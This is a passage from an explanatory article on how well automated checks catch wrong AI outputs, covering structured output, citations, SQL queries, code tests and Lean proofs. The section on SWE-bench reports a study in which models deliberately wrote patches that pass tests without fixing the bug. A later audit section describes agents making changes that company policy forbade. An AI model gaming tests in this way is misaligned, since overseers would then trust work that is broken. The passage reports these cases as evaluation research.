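All of these commercial models were available by April 2026, and the results may not apply to their successors. Newer commercial models seemed to lose less from schema enforcement, but the values they produce can still be wrong, as the meeting transcripts show.

The difference between validity and correctness is especially clear in tool calls, where a model names a function and supplies its arguments for other software to run. Luv Verma tested three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Enforcing a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, and its share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. The most likely explanation for the rise in correct calls is that some were already correct but in a form the parser rejected. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every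 time, and enforcement did not change their accuracy, which was 55.5% and 54.5% respectively.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B score about the same on validity and differ only slightly in accuracy. Verma then gave them requests that none of the available functions suited, so the right response was to call nothing. Llama-3.1-8B correctly made no call 79% of the time, compared with 46% for Mistral-7B.

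## Does a citation that is present and real support its claim?

A schema check looks only at the output, while a citation points to an outside source that a reader can open. Whether the citation connects the output to the facts depends on which of four things someone has checked: that the citation is present, that the cited source exists, that the source supports the claim, and that the claim is true.

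### One claim, four tests

Suppose a model tells a lawyer that American courts judge abortion laws by whether they place an "undue burden" on women seeking abortions. If the model gives no source, the answer fails a presence check. If it cites an invented case, the answer passes that check but fails an existence check. Citing *Kontrick v. Ryan*, a real Supreme Court decision from 2004, would pass both checks, but the case concerns bankruptcy deadlines and doesn't support the claim. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* does support it, because the Supreme Court adopted the undue-burden standard there in 1992. But the claim is still false, because the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022 and courts now apply a more lenient test called rational basis review.

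Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that last error in a commercial product, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, which relied on the overruled standard.

A case that doesn't exist can't support anything, so the first three tests build on each other. Truth is a separate test, since a model could correctly name rational basis review but cite an invented case for it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, therefore has its judge model give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge may use extra sources to decide whether the claim is true, but not whether the citation supports it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), which deals with health information, adds a test of whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which includes being current, a requirement *Casey* would fail.

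### Dead links and invented links

Software can test whether a web address works, but a failed link may point to a real page that has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished such links from invented addresses in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. (Deep research agents are programs that run many web searches and write long reports with citations.) They requested each address automatically and counted it as failed if the server didn't answer or returned an error other than "forbidden", which many publishers send to any automated visitor. Then they looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none, because the address had probably never existed.

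| System | Failed links | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's agent had more failed links than GPT-4o with search but fewer than half as many invented ones, so comparing raw failure rates would wrongly suggest that the agent invents more links. The agent's stale links suggest that it found real pages through an out-of-date search index.

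Rao and colleagues report pooled results in which two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models that only had a search tool. However, 73% of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the search models, so the pooled gap reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general.

A second test covered 168,021 links that three newer models gave when answering expert questions in 32 fields. The share of links that failed, including stale ones, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied more, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

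The invented-link rates could be too high or too low, although they are described as lower bounds. A real page that the archive never copied counts as invented, which pushes the rates up.

In the correction step, the models had a small program called urlhealth, which ran the same two look-ups while they were still working on their answers. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10% to 20% of links stayed unclassified, mostly because sites block automated visitors, but 89% of a sample of these were live when tested in a real browser. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were bad.

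Evidently, developers can mostly fix the problem of citations that don't exist. But urlhealth requests the address without reading the page, so it can't check whether a replacement link supports the claim.

### Invented references in print

Some of these references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and obscure sources had always made some titles impossible to find, so they used the share of unfindable titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in four archives in 2025. By August of that year, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law.

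An audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* confirmed 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in the biomedical archive PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The figures probably differ because Topaz's team counted references it could identify individually, while Zhao's estimated a statistical excess. Both teams found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

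Smaller counts in computing also show an increase:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.
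- In the courts, a public database had recorded more than 1,400 rulings on filings with AI hallucinations by May 2026, as Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, notes.

Checking only a citation's format would miss most of the biomedical cases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the invented references in the *Lancet* audit were correctly formatted and on topic, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers. Looking up the title would catch them, but a failed look-up doesn't prove that a reference was invented. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 candidates and confirmed only 30 after cautious checking by hand.

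A reference that really is invented is evidence about the rest of the paper. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though moderators don't systematically check reference lists. Moderation still let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references. Peer review stopped an even smaller share, as 85.3% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

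### Does the page support the claim?

To test support, somebody has to read the source. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, automated this for reports on 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English:

1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists each statement in a report with the address it cites.
2. The judge removes duplicates, so that a fact repeated with the same source counts once.
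3. A program downloads the text of each cited page.
4. The judge decides whether that text gives enough evidence for the statement.

*Citation accuracy* is the share of these pairs that pass. Despite its name, it measures only whether the cited page supports the statement, so a false statement passes if the page contains the same falsehood. It also ignores statements without a citation. A second measure, *effective citations*, is the average number of pairs that pass per report.

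Among 16 systems, citation accuracy ranged from 39.4% for one of Perplexity's search models to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search. The four deep research agents fell between 78.0% (OpenAI) and 90.2% (Perplexity). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations but the lowest score for overall report quality, which covers depth, completeness, readability and following instructions.

These scores don't carry over well from one set of tasks to another. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) applied the same scoring to longer and more demanding versions of the tasks. Gemini's agent fell from 81.4% to 57.1%, and Perplexity's from 90.2% to 5.3%. The team attributes the low scores to the harder prompts, but Perplexity's result looks more like a measurement error, because its reports averaged 29 effective citations, which at 5.3% accuracy would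 require more than 550 citations per report.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of whether a citation exists and whether it supports its claim. It applies three tests to every citation from 14 models: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts. The third test, called "Fact Check", compares the claim with the cited page and does not check whether the claim is true.

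| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. Across the 11 commercial models, working links correlate only weakly with support (about 0.26), and with so few models that correlation can't be distinguished from zero. On-topic pages are a somewhat better sign of support, with a correlation of about 0.58.

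When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the scoring software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not be meant to support. This could lower the support rates, but it would hardly explain why they differ by almost 30 points between two models with nearly perfect links.

### Expert judgments in medicine and law

A model made nearly all the judgments of support described so far, so it matters whether experts would agree with them. A Stanford team built SourceCheckup, which breaks a model's answer to a medical question into single statements and checks each against the sources given. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of an earlier version, reports that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

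Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by their sources, and that some contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement.

Magesh and colleagues reviewed answers to more than 200 legal questions by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so their rate combines the third and fourth tests. In one case, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, and the statement it attributed to that paragraph was probably wrong too. Checking only that the cited document exists would have missed this, because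 the Rules themselves are real.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. The remaining answers were incomplete, for instance because the tool refused or gave no citation. Among complete answers, about one in five from Lexis+ AI and more than two in five from Westlaw's tool contained a false statement or a false citation. These were products from May 2024, as LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) points out, so the rates probably don't describe the current versions.

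### A missing citation or a made-up fact?

A claim can fail a support check because the model made it up, or because the system read it in a good source and then lost the citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in three open-source deep research systems. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator agent directs the work and assembles the report.

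They measured *citation recall*, the share of claims needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Unlike the citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench, it counts an uncited claim as a failure. For each failed sentence they started from the agent that wrote the report and compared the sentence with the material that agent had received. If the agent had passed the information on correctly, they moved back to the agent that supplied it, and continued until they found where the error began. There were four kinds of error:

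- *Hallucination*: the agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports it, but the supporting part had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the agent had a cited source and dropped the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
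|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent fails the support check on more than 70% of its claims, but only about one failure in nine is a hallucination. Some of its reports cite the identification numbers of its own internal notes instead of the web pages the notes are based on. In TrajectoryKit, almost every failure is a hallucination, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. A failed support check is therefore a strong warning about the content of a TrajectoryKit report, but in MS-Agent's reports it mostly indicates faulty citations. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the difference comes from model strength, since TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, but they didn't test this by swapping models.

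Tracing the errors also suggested two fixes for AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the web pages. The notes were wrong or badly cited in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 3.8% for the extracts. The second fix added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 64.5% to 70% on a larger set of tasks. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

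A judge model did the tracing. On 50 sentences, its labels matched the human annotators' final labels 76% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show large differences between systems, but too low to assign fault for a particular sentence.

### Checking citations without a judge

Judge models cost money and make mistakes, so some developers prefer exact rules. VerityGate, which Gupta built, applies them to systems in which ordinary software computes an answer and a language model explains it. In his test case, an optimiser chooses credit cards for a household and the model writes the reasons. Along with each sentence the model must fill in a structured record that declares the evidence, names and numbers that the sentence uses. Four "gates" then compare the record with the optimiser's output:

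1. Every declared evidence identifier must exist in that output.
2. Every declared name, such as a card or a spending category, must be on the list of allowed names.
3. Every declared number must match an allowed number character for character.
4. The evidence must be of the right type, so that a comparison of two cards, for example, cites a record of which card wins in a category.

A claim that fails any gate goes back to the model once for repair, and the reader sees only claims that pass. In one of Gupta's examples, the model wrote that one card beats "amex-gold" on dining by $691.60. The evidence and the number were valid, but "amex-gold" was not on the list, so the second gate rejected the claim. Checking an explanation with 14 claims typically takes about nine millionths of a second.

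The gates check only the record, not the sentence. Another of Gupta's examples says that a card earns $1031.00 and has a fee of $0.00, but its simplified record declares only the number 1031.00. If the model had written a fee of $95.00 and left the record unchanged, the claim would still have passed. Declared numbers can also be misused, because the third gate checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the evidence. A sentence that gives one card the earnings of another can therefore pass all four gates. Gupta limits the guarantee to the declared fields and warns against presenting a "verified" label as a promise of complete accuracy.

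The rejections are just as hard to interpret, because they are weak evidence of how often the prose was false. Before repair, 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o mini and 47.9% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. After one repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failing claims broke the fourth gate's rule about evidence types, and only one also had a bad number.

Gupta had three people judge whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers found in the evidence. The sample left out claims that the fourth gate had rejected. The majority verdict matched VerityGate's on half of the claims, about what chance would produce. VerityGate rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because it treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. It passed another claim that all three rejected, because the model had declared nothing for the gates to check. The sample is small, but both kinds of disagreement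 follow directly from VerityGate's design.

### Do more citations go with fewer errors?

Few studies grade a report's factual accuracy separately from its citations. The best evidence that the two are linked comes from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task. About half cover facts that the report must get right, and about an eighth cover its citations, mainly whether it cites primary sources. Across the seven systems tested, the scores for factual accuracy and citation quality have a correlation of about 0.96. Perplexity's own agent scored highest on both, with 67.9% for accuracy and 64.6% for citations, while OpenAI's o4-mini agent scored 39.7% and 42.5%.

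These results don't show that good citations make a report accurate. Accuracy also correlates with *presentation*, at about 0.88, so a clear layout predicts accuracy nearly as well as good citations do. The simplest explanation is that better systems do better at everything. One judge model also graded all the criteria, and four of the seven systems run on two Claude models. The results compare whole systems, so they can't show whether the better-cited claims within a report are more often true.

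The legal study also gives some support, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than either Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool. But these two tools search a database of cases before they answer, which may improve accuracy whether or not they show citations.

*DREAM* (2026), another benchmark for deep research, has a counterexample. Among three open-source agents, Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score, 58.15, but scored only 4.78 for citation integrity. It rarely attached claims to specific sources. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, so here too the model may explain the accuracy. A rule that rejected every report without proper citations would have rejected reports from the most accurate of the three agents.

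Rao and colleagues found no sign that more citations are better. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question and 8.5% failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer addresses than GPT-5.1, 28 per question, but more of them failed (9.4%). Three models from different companies can't establish a trend.

Onweller and colleagues tested the same models with different limits on how much they could search. When the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts from different pages when there are too many to combine. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout, so neither check would have detected the decline.

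## Do checks that compile or run the output come closer to the truth?

Besides parsing code, a computer can run a database query, try a program on test inputs, or verify a mathematical proof step by step. These checks reject many errors that would pass any schema. How many they reject depends on what they compare the output with, which somebody has to supply: a reference query, a set of inputs with the right answers, or a formal statement of the theorem.

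### A query that runs and a query that is right

Many companies use language models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A database rejects a query that breaks SQL's grammar or names a missing column, so anyone can check whether a query runs. Researchers usually check whether it is right by comparing the rows it returns with those from a *reference query* that a person wrote for the same question.

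Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, measured how often generated queries ran and how often their answers were correct, using 96 questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records. With worked examples in the prompt, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote queries that ran 97.9% of the time, and 83.5% of its answers matched the reference rows. The share of correct answers rose to 91.5% when it included mismatches that a judge model accepted as equally good. Checking whether queries ran therefore caught about a quarter of the wrong answers by that standard (2.1% out of 8.5%), and about an eighth under the stricter row matching.

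A second version of the system used the database to check each query first and sent failures back to the model for another try. This fixed all 160 failures in the experiment, so every query this version produced ran. But in both versions, about 85% of the queries that ran returned matching rows. As with constrained decoding, when every output passes the check, passing doesn't help distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

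### The right rows by chance

Comparing rows is a stronger test, but a wrong query can pass it by luck. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that leaves out a salary condition. Suppose the question is which engineers earn more than $50,000, and the test database has three employees:

| name | department | salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Engineering | 62,000 |
| Ben | Engineering | 71,000 |
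| Chloe | Sales | 48,000 |

```sql
-- reference query
SELECT name FROM staff
WHERE department = 'Engineering' AND salary > 50000;

-- the model's query
SELECT name FROM staff
WHERE department = 'Engineering';
```

Both queries return Ana and Ben, so the check accepts the model's query. That query will start giving wrong answers when the company hires an engineer for $45,000. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports an actual case in which a query that didn't remove duplicates passed because the test database had none.

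Testing on more databases makes a wrong query less likely to pass by luck. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the reference queries of Spider, a standard benchmark, such as dropping a condition or flipping a comparison. They kept 832 edited queries whose results differed from the originals' on at least one database in a larger suite. Of these, 7% still passed when tested only on the single database that comes with the benchmark.

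That is a detection rate of 93%, but models' mistakes are not random edits. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) took ten systems' queries that had passed BIRD, another standard benchmark. For each query, they used a verification program to search for a small database on which it and the reference query would return different results. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8% because the search found such a database for nearly a fifth of its passing queries.

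### When the reference query is wrong

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of these disagreements and found that the model's query was the main problem in only 26%, while the reference was the main problem in more than half. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal blood test. The reference query should have excluded two kinds of normal result, but a logic error made it exclude only one. The model's query excluded both. The two queries happened to return the same date of birth on the benchmark's data, so their results did not reveal the error in the reference.

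In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% of those they could check in the newer Spider 2.0-Snow. These errors include ambiguous questions as well as faulty queries. In one example, the reference query for enrolment in "grades 1 through 12" also counted kindergarten. After they corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples, one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to first among 16 systems.

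Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge two models' answers instead of relying on the reference. The experts didn't know which answers had passed tests on several dozen databases per subject. For the two models, they judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed to be wrong, compared with 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed.

The suite accepted about 86% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Combining these figures gives rough detection rates of 25% for the first model and 46% for the second, with false alarm rates of 11% and 21%. J is therefore only about 0.14 and 0.25. A query that agrees with the reference on dozens of databases is somewhat more likely to be right, but by much less than such a strict test would suggest.

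### Compiling and passing tests

A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, and often code that uses undefined names or mixes incompatible types. A function that should add two numbers but subtracts them will still compile. A test that runs it on 2 and 3 and expects 5 will catch the mistake, but one that uses 2 and 0 won't, because 2 − 0 and 2 + 0 are both 2.

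Benchmarks use many tests per problem, but wrong programs still pass. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own automatic judge. The judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. It also runs a finite set of tests, so the true shares may be higher.

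The 20% and 40% are shares of *accepted* solutions, so they don't give the detection rate. To measure that rate, Ma and colleagues collected wrong programs that people had submitted to contest sites. On 101 problems, LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.85% of these programs, but they caught every known wrong program on only 19.61% of the problems. The detection rate is probably higher for model-written code, because models' bugs are less varied than people's and the tests miss them less often.

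Adding random tests helps less than one might expect, because many of them catch the same bugs. If a single test catches a wrong program with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests catch it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. But if the tests have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ of them are worth only about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent tests. That number never exceeds $1/\rho$, so the detection rate levels off at about

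$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, for example, even a million tests are equivalent to only five independent ones and catch about 83% of wrong programs. No number of tests on non-empty lists will catch a bug that appears only when a list is empty.

Ma and colleagues got better results by basing the tests on people's correct and incorrect solutions. On a harder set of 270 problems, 50 such tests caught 90.6% of wrong programs, compared with 81.1% for 50 random ones. They still caught every wrong program on only about a third of the problems. (Tests that a model writes for its own code have the further weakness that one misunderstanding can spoil both.)

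### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these issues and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. It succeeded on 22.4% of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%.

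Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently on some input. Without that step, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because the supposedly wrong patches on three tasks were the correct fix. A difference in behaviour doesn't always mean an error. Only 21.8% of tasks had Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed on an input the issue describes. Other patches were plainly wrong, such as one that skipped the fix only when one of two particular test functions called the code.

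The attacking models could see the tests and were trying to fool them, so these figures measure how many tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch, not how many ordinary passing patches are wrong. The two rates can differ widely. On DeepSWE, a similar benchmark, *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference fix still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after one piece of it was removed. But when Rajan had models review 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, they judged only 12 to be wrong.

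The share was higher among 873 passing patches from a set of training data, of which the first reviewing model labeled 6.9% as wrong fixes. One patch it labeled wrong loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. No person checked these labels, and the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% in other reviews.

A stricter test suite finds more failures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. However, some of the rejected patches may have been correct. For 53 of the 500 tasks, an early version of the new tests checked for behaviour specific to the reference patch, and the project had to revise or remove those tests.

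Existing tests can also reject correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set, and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them could do so. In each case, a model had written an alternative fix that followed the task's description but failed the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in its first version. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong patch than it seems, and making tests stricter can lower the share of wrong patches they accept while raising the share of correct patches they reject.

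### A proof of the wrong theorem

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks whether every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem. The proof covers every case, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. For a function $f$ on a set $K$, a faithful translation has to conclude that

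$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : f(y) \leq f(x),$$

which means that one point $x$ is at least as high as all the others. Suppose a model swaps the first two parts:

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K : f(y) \leq f(x).$$

The statement is now only that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and someone who saw only that the proof passed might think Lean had verified the original theorem.

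Some mistranslations are easier to catch. If the model omits the requirement that $K$ contains at least one point, the statement is false and cannot be proved, so the failed proof is a warning. Mistakes that leave a statement provable are more dangerous because no failed proof reveals them.

### How many translations into Lean are faithful?

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, leaving the proofs blank. Lean then *type-checked* each translation, testing whether the names exist and the parts fit together. If a translation passed, it counted as compiling, and judge models graded whether its meaning was right.

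| System | Compiles | Compiles and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with search and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Three human reviewers checked all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority found 54 of them wrong. A separate human review found errors in about 4% of the accepted translations. Together, these results suggest that roughly 30% of the agent's compiling translations were wrong.

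One of the errors came from how Lean's mathematical library defines matrix inverses. The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions without containing the identity. The translation is therefore false, even though it looks like the textbook's sentence.

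Lean's error messages helped the agent write more statements that compiled, but a smaller share of them were judged faithful translations. When GPT-5.2 had these messages as its only tool, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. The faithful share therefore fell from 83% to 63%.

For the two newest models, grading errors seem to explain most of the gap between how many translations compiled and how many were judged faithful. GPT-5.2, the only judge for their translations, rejected 54 that compiled, but a closer review by two other models found real errors in only 4. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, earlier figures probably overstate how often current models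 mistranslate material of this kind. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites one such figure from FormalMATH, where a check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that were valid Lean.

### What a person still has to check

Of the three kinds of check, a Lean proof requires the least trust. A mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but can skip the proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines. Software can help by searching for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that many defects can't be found without understanding what the statement means.

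Tests are harder to review because the problem is usually an input nobody thought of. A programmer can confirm that every expected answer is right and still not know which cases are missing. Passing a good test suite rules out far more wrong programs than compiling does, but the evidence is strongest for inputs similar to those in the tests.

Row comparison requires a reference query, which is usually unavailable outside a benchmark. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that no reference query exists for the questions users ask a working system. In practice, the only check left is often whether the query runs, and that check caught no more than about a quarter of the wrong answers about Chicago crime.

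## How can one test whether a check separates true outputs from false ones?

The people who run a working system rarely have reference answers, so they have to test a check by auditing it. They label a sample of real outputs as true or false without relying on the check, then compare the labels with the check's results. A badly chosen sample can make a weak check look excellent.

### Setting up an audit

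Auditors should decide what counts as a true output before they look at any. For invoice records, they have to decide whether to check against the printed invoice or the amount the customer owes, and whether one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. Some outputs need several labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations for whether the agent completed the task, whether it followed company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

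The labels can't come from the checker itself, however consistent it is. When the judge model in Im's study saw the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it passed at least 10 of the 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. (The rule took the first fact from the benchmark, so a company couldn't apply it to live requests.)

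The sample has to include both outputs that passed the check and outputs that failed it. Auditors can sample the two groups at different rates, as long as they choose at random within each group and record the rates.

Labellers shouldn't see the check's verdicts, because they will probably look harder for a fault in an output they know was rejected. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of labels for patterns of thought in text, dealt with a similar problem by having experts compare a model's label with the existing one in random order, so they couldn't tell which was which. In an audit, it is enough to mix the accepted and rejected outputs and hide the verdicts.

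Even careful labels need to be reviewed where they disagree with the check. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for invented citations, audited its own labels and reclassified 27 references as real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as invented, and those flags had appeared correct until the audit showed they were false alarms.

Auditors should then report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, because overall agreement with the labels can hide a very poor detection rate. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time, while accepting every comment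 would give 92.5% agreement. The judge's J of 0.21 shows that its verdicts carry some information about validity, but only a little.

### How many outputs to label

If auditors label 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no errors, the error rate among all accepted outputs could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this bound.

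If the auditors find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 4%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small proportions, runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistaken labels or outputs that change after the audit.

Estimating a detection rate takes many more labels, because only the wrong outputs count towards it. To estimate a detection rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, auditors need roughly 80 wrong outputs. If 4% of outputs are wrong, they would have to label about 2,000 at random to find that many. Im's study included only 11 forbidden changes, so a rule that caught them all could still have a true detection rate as low as 76%.

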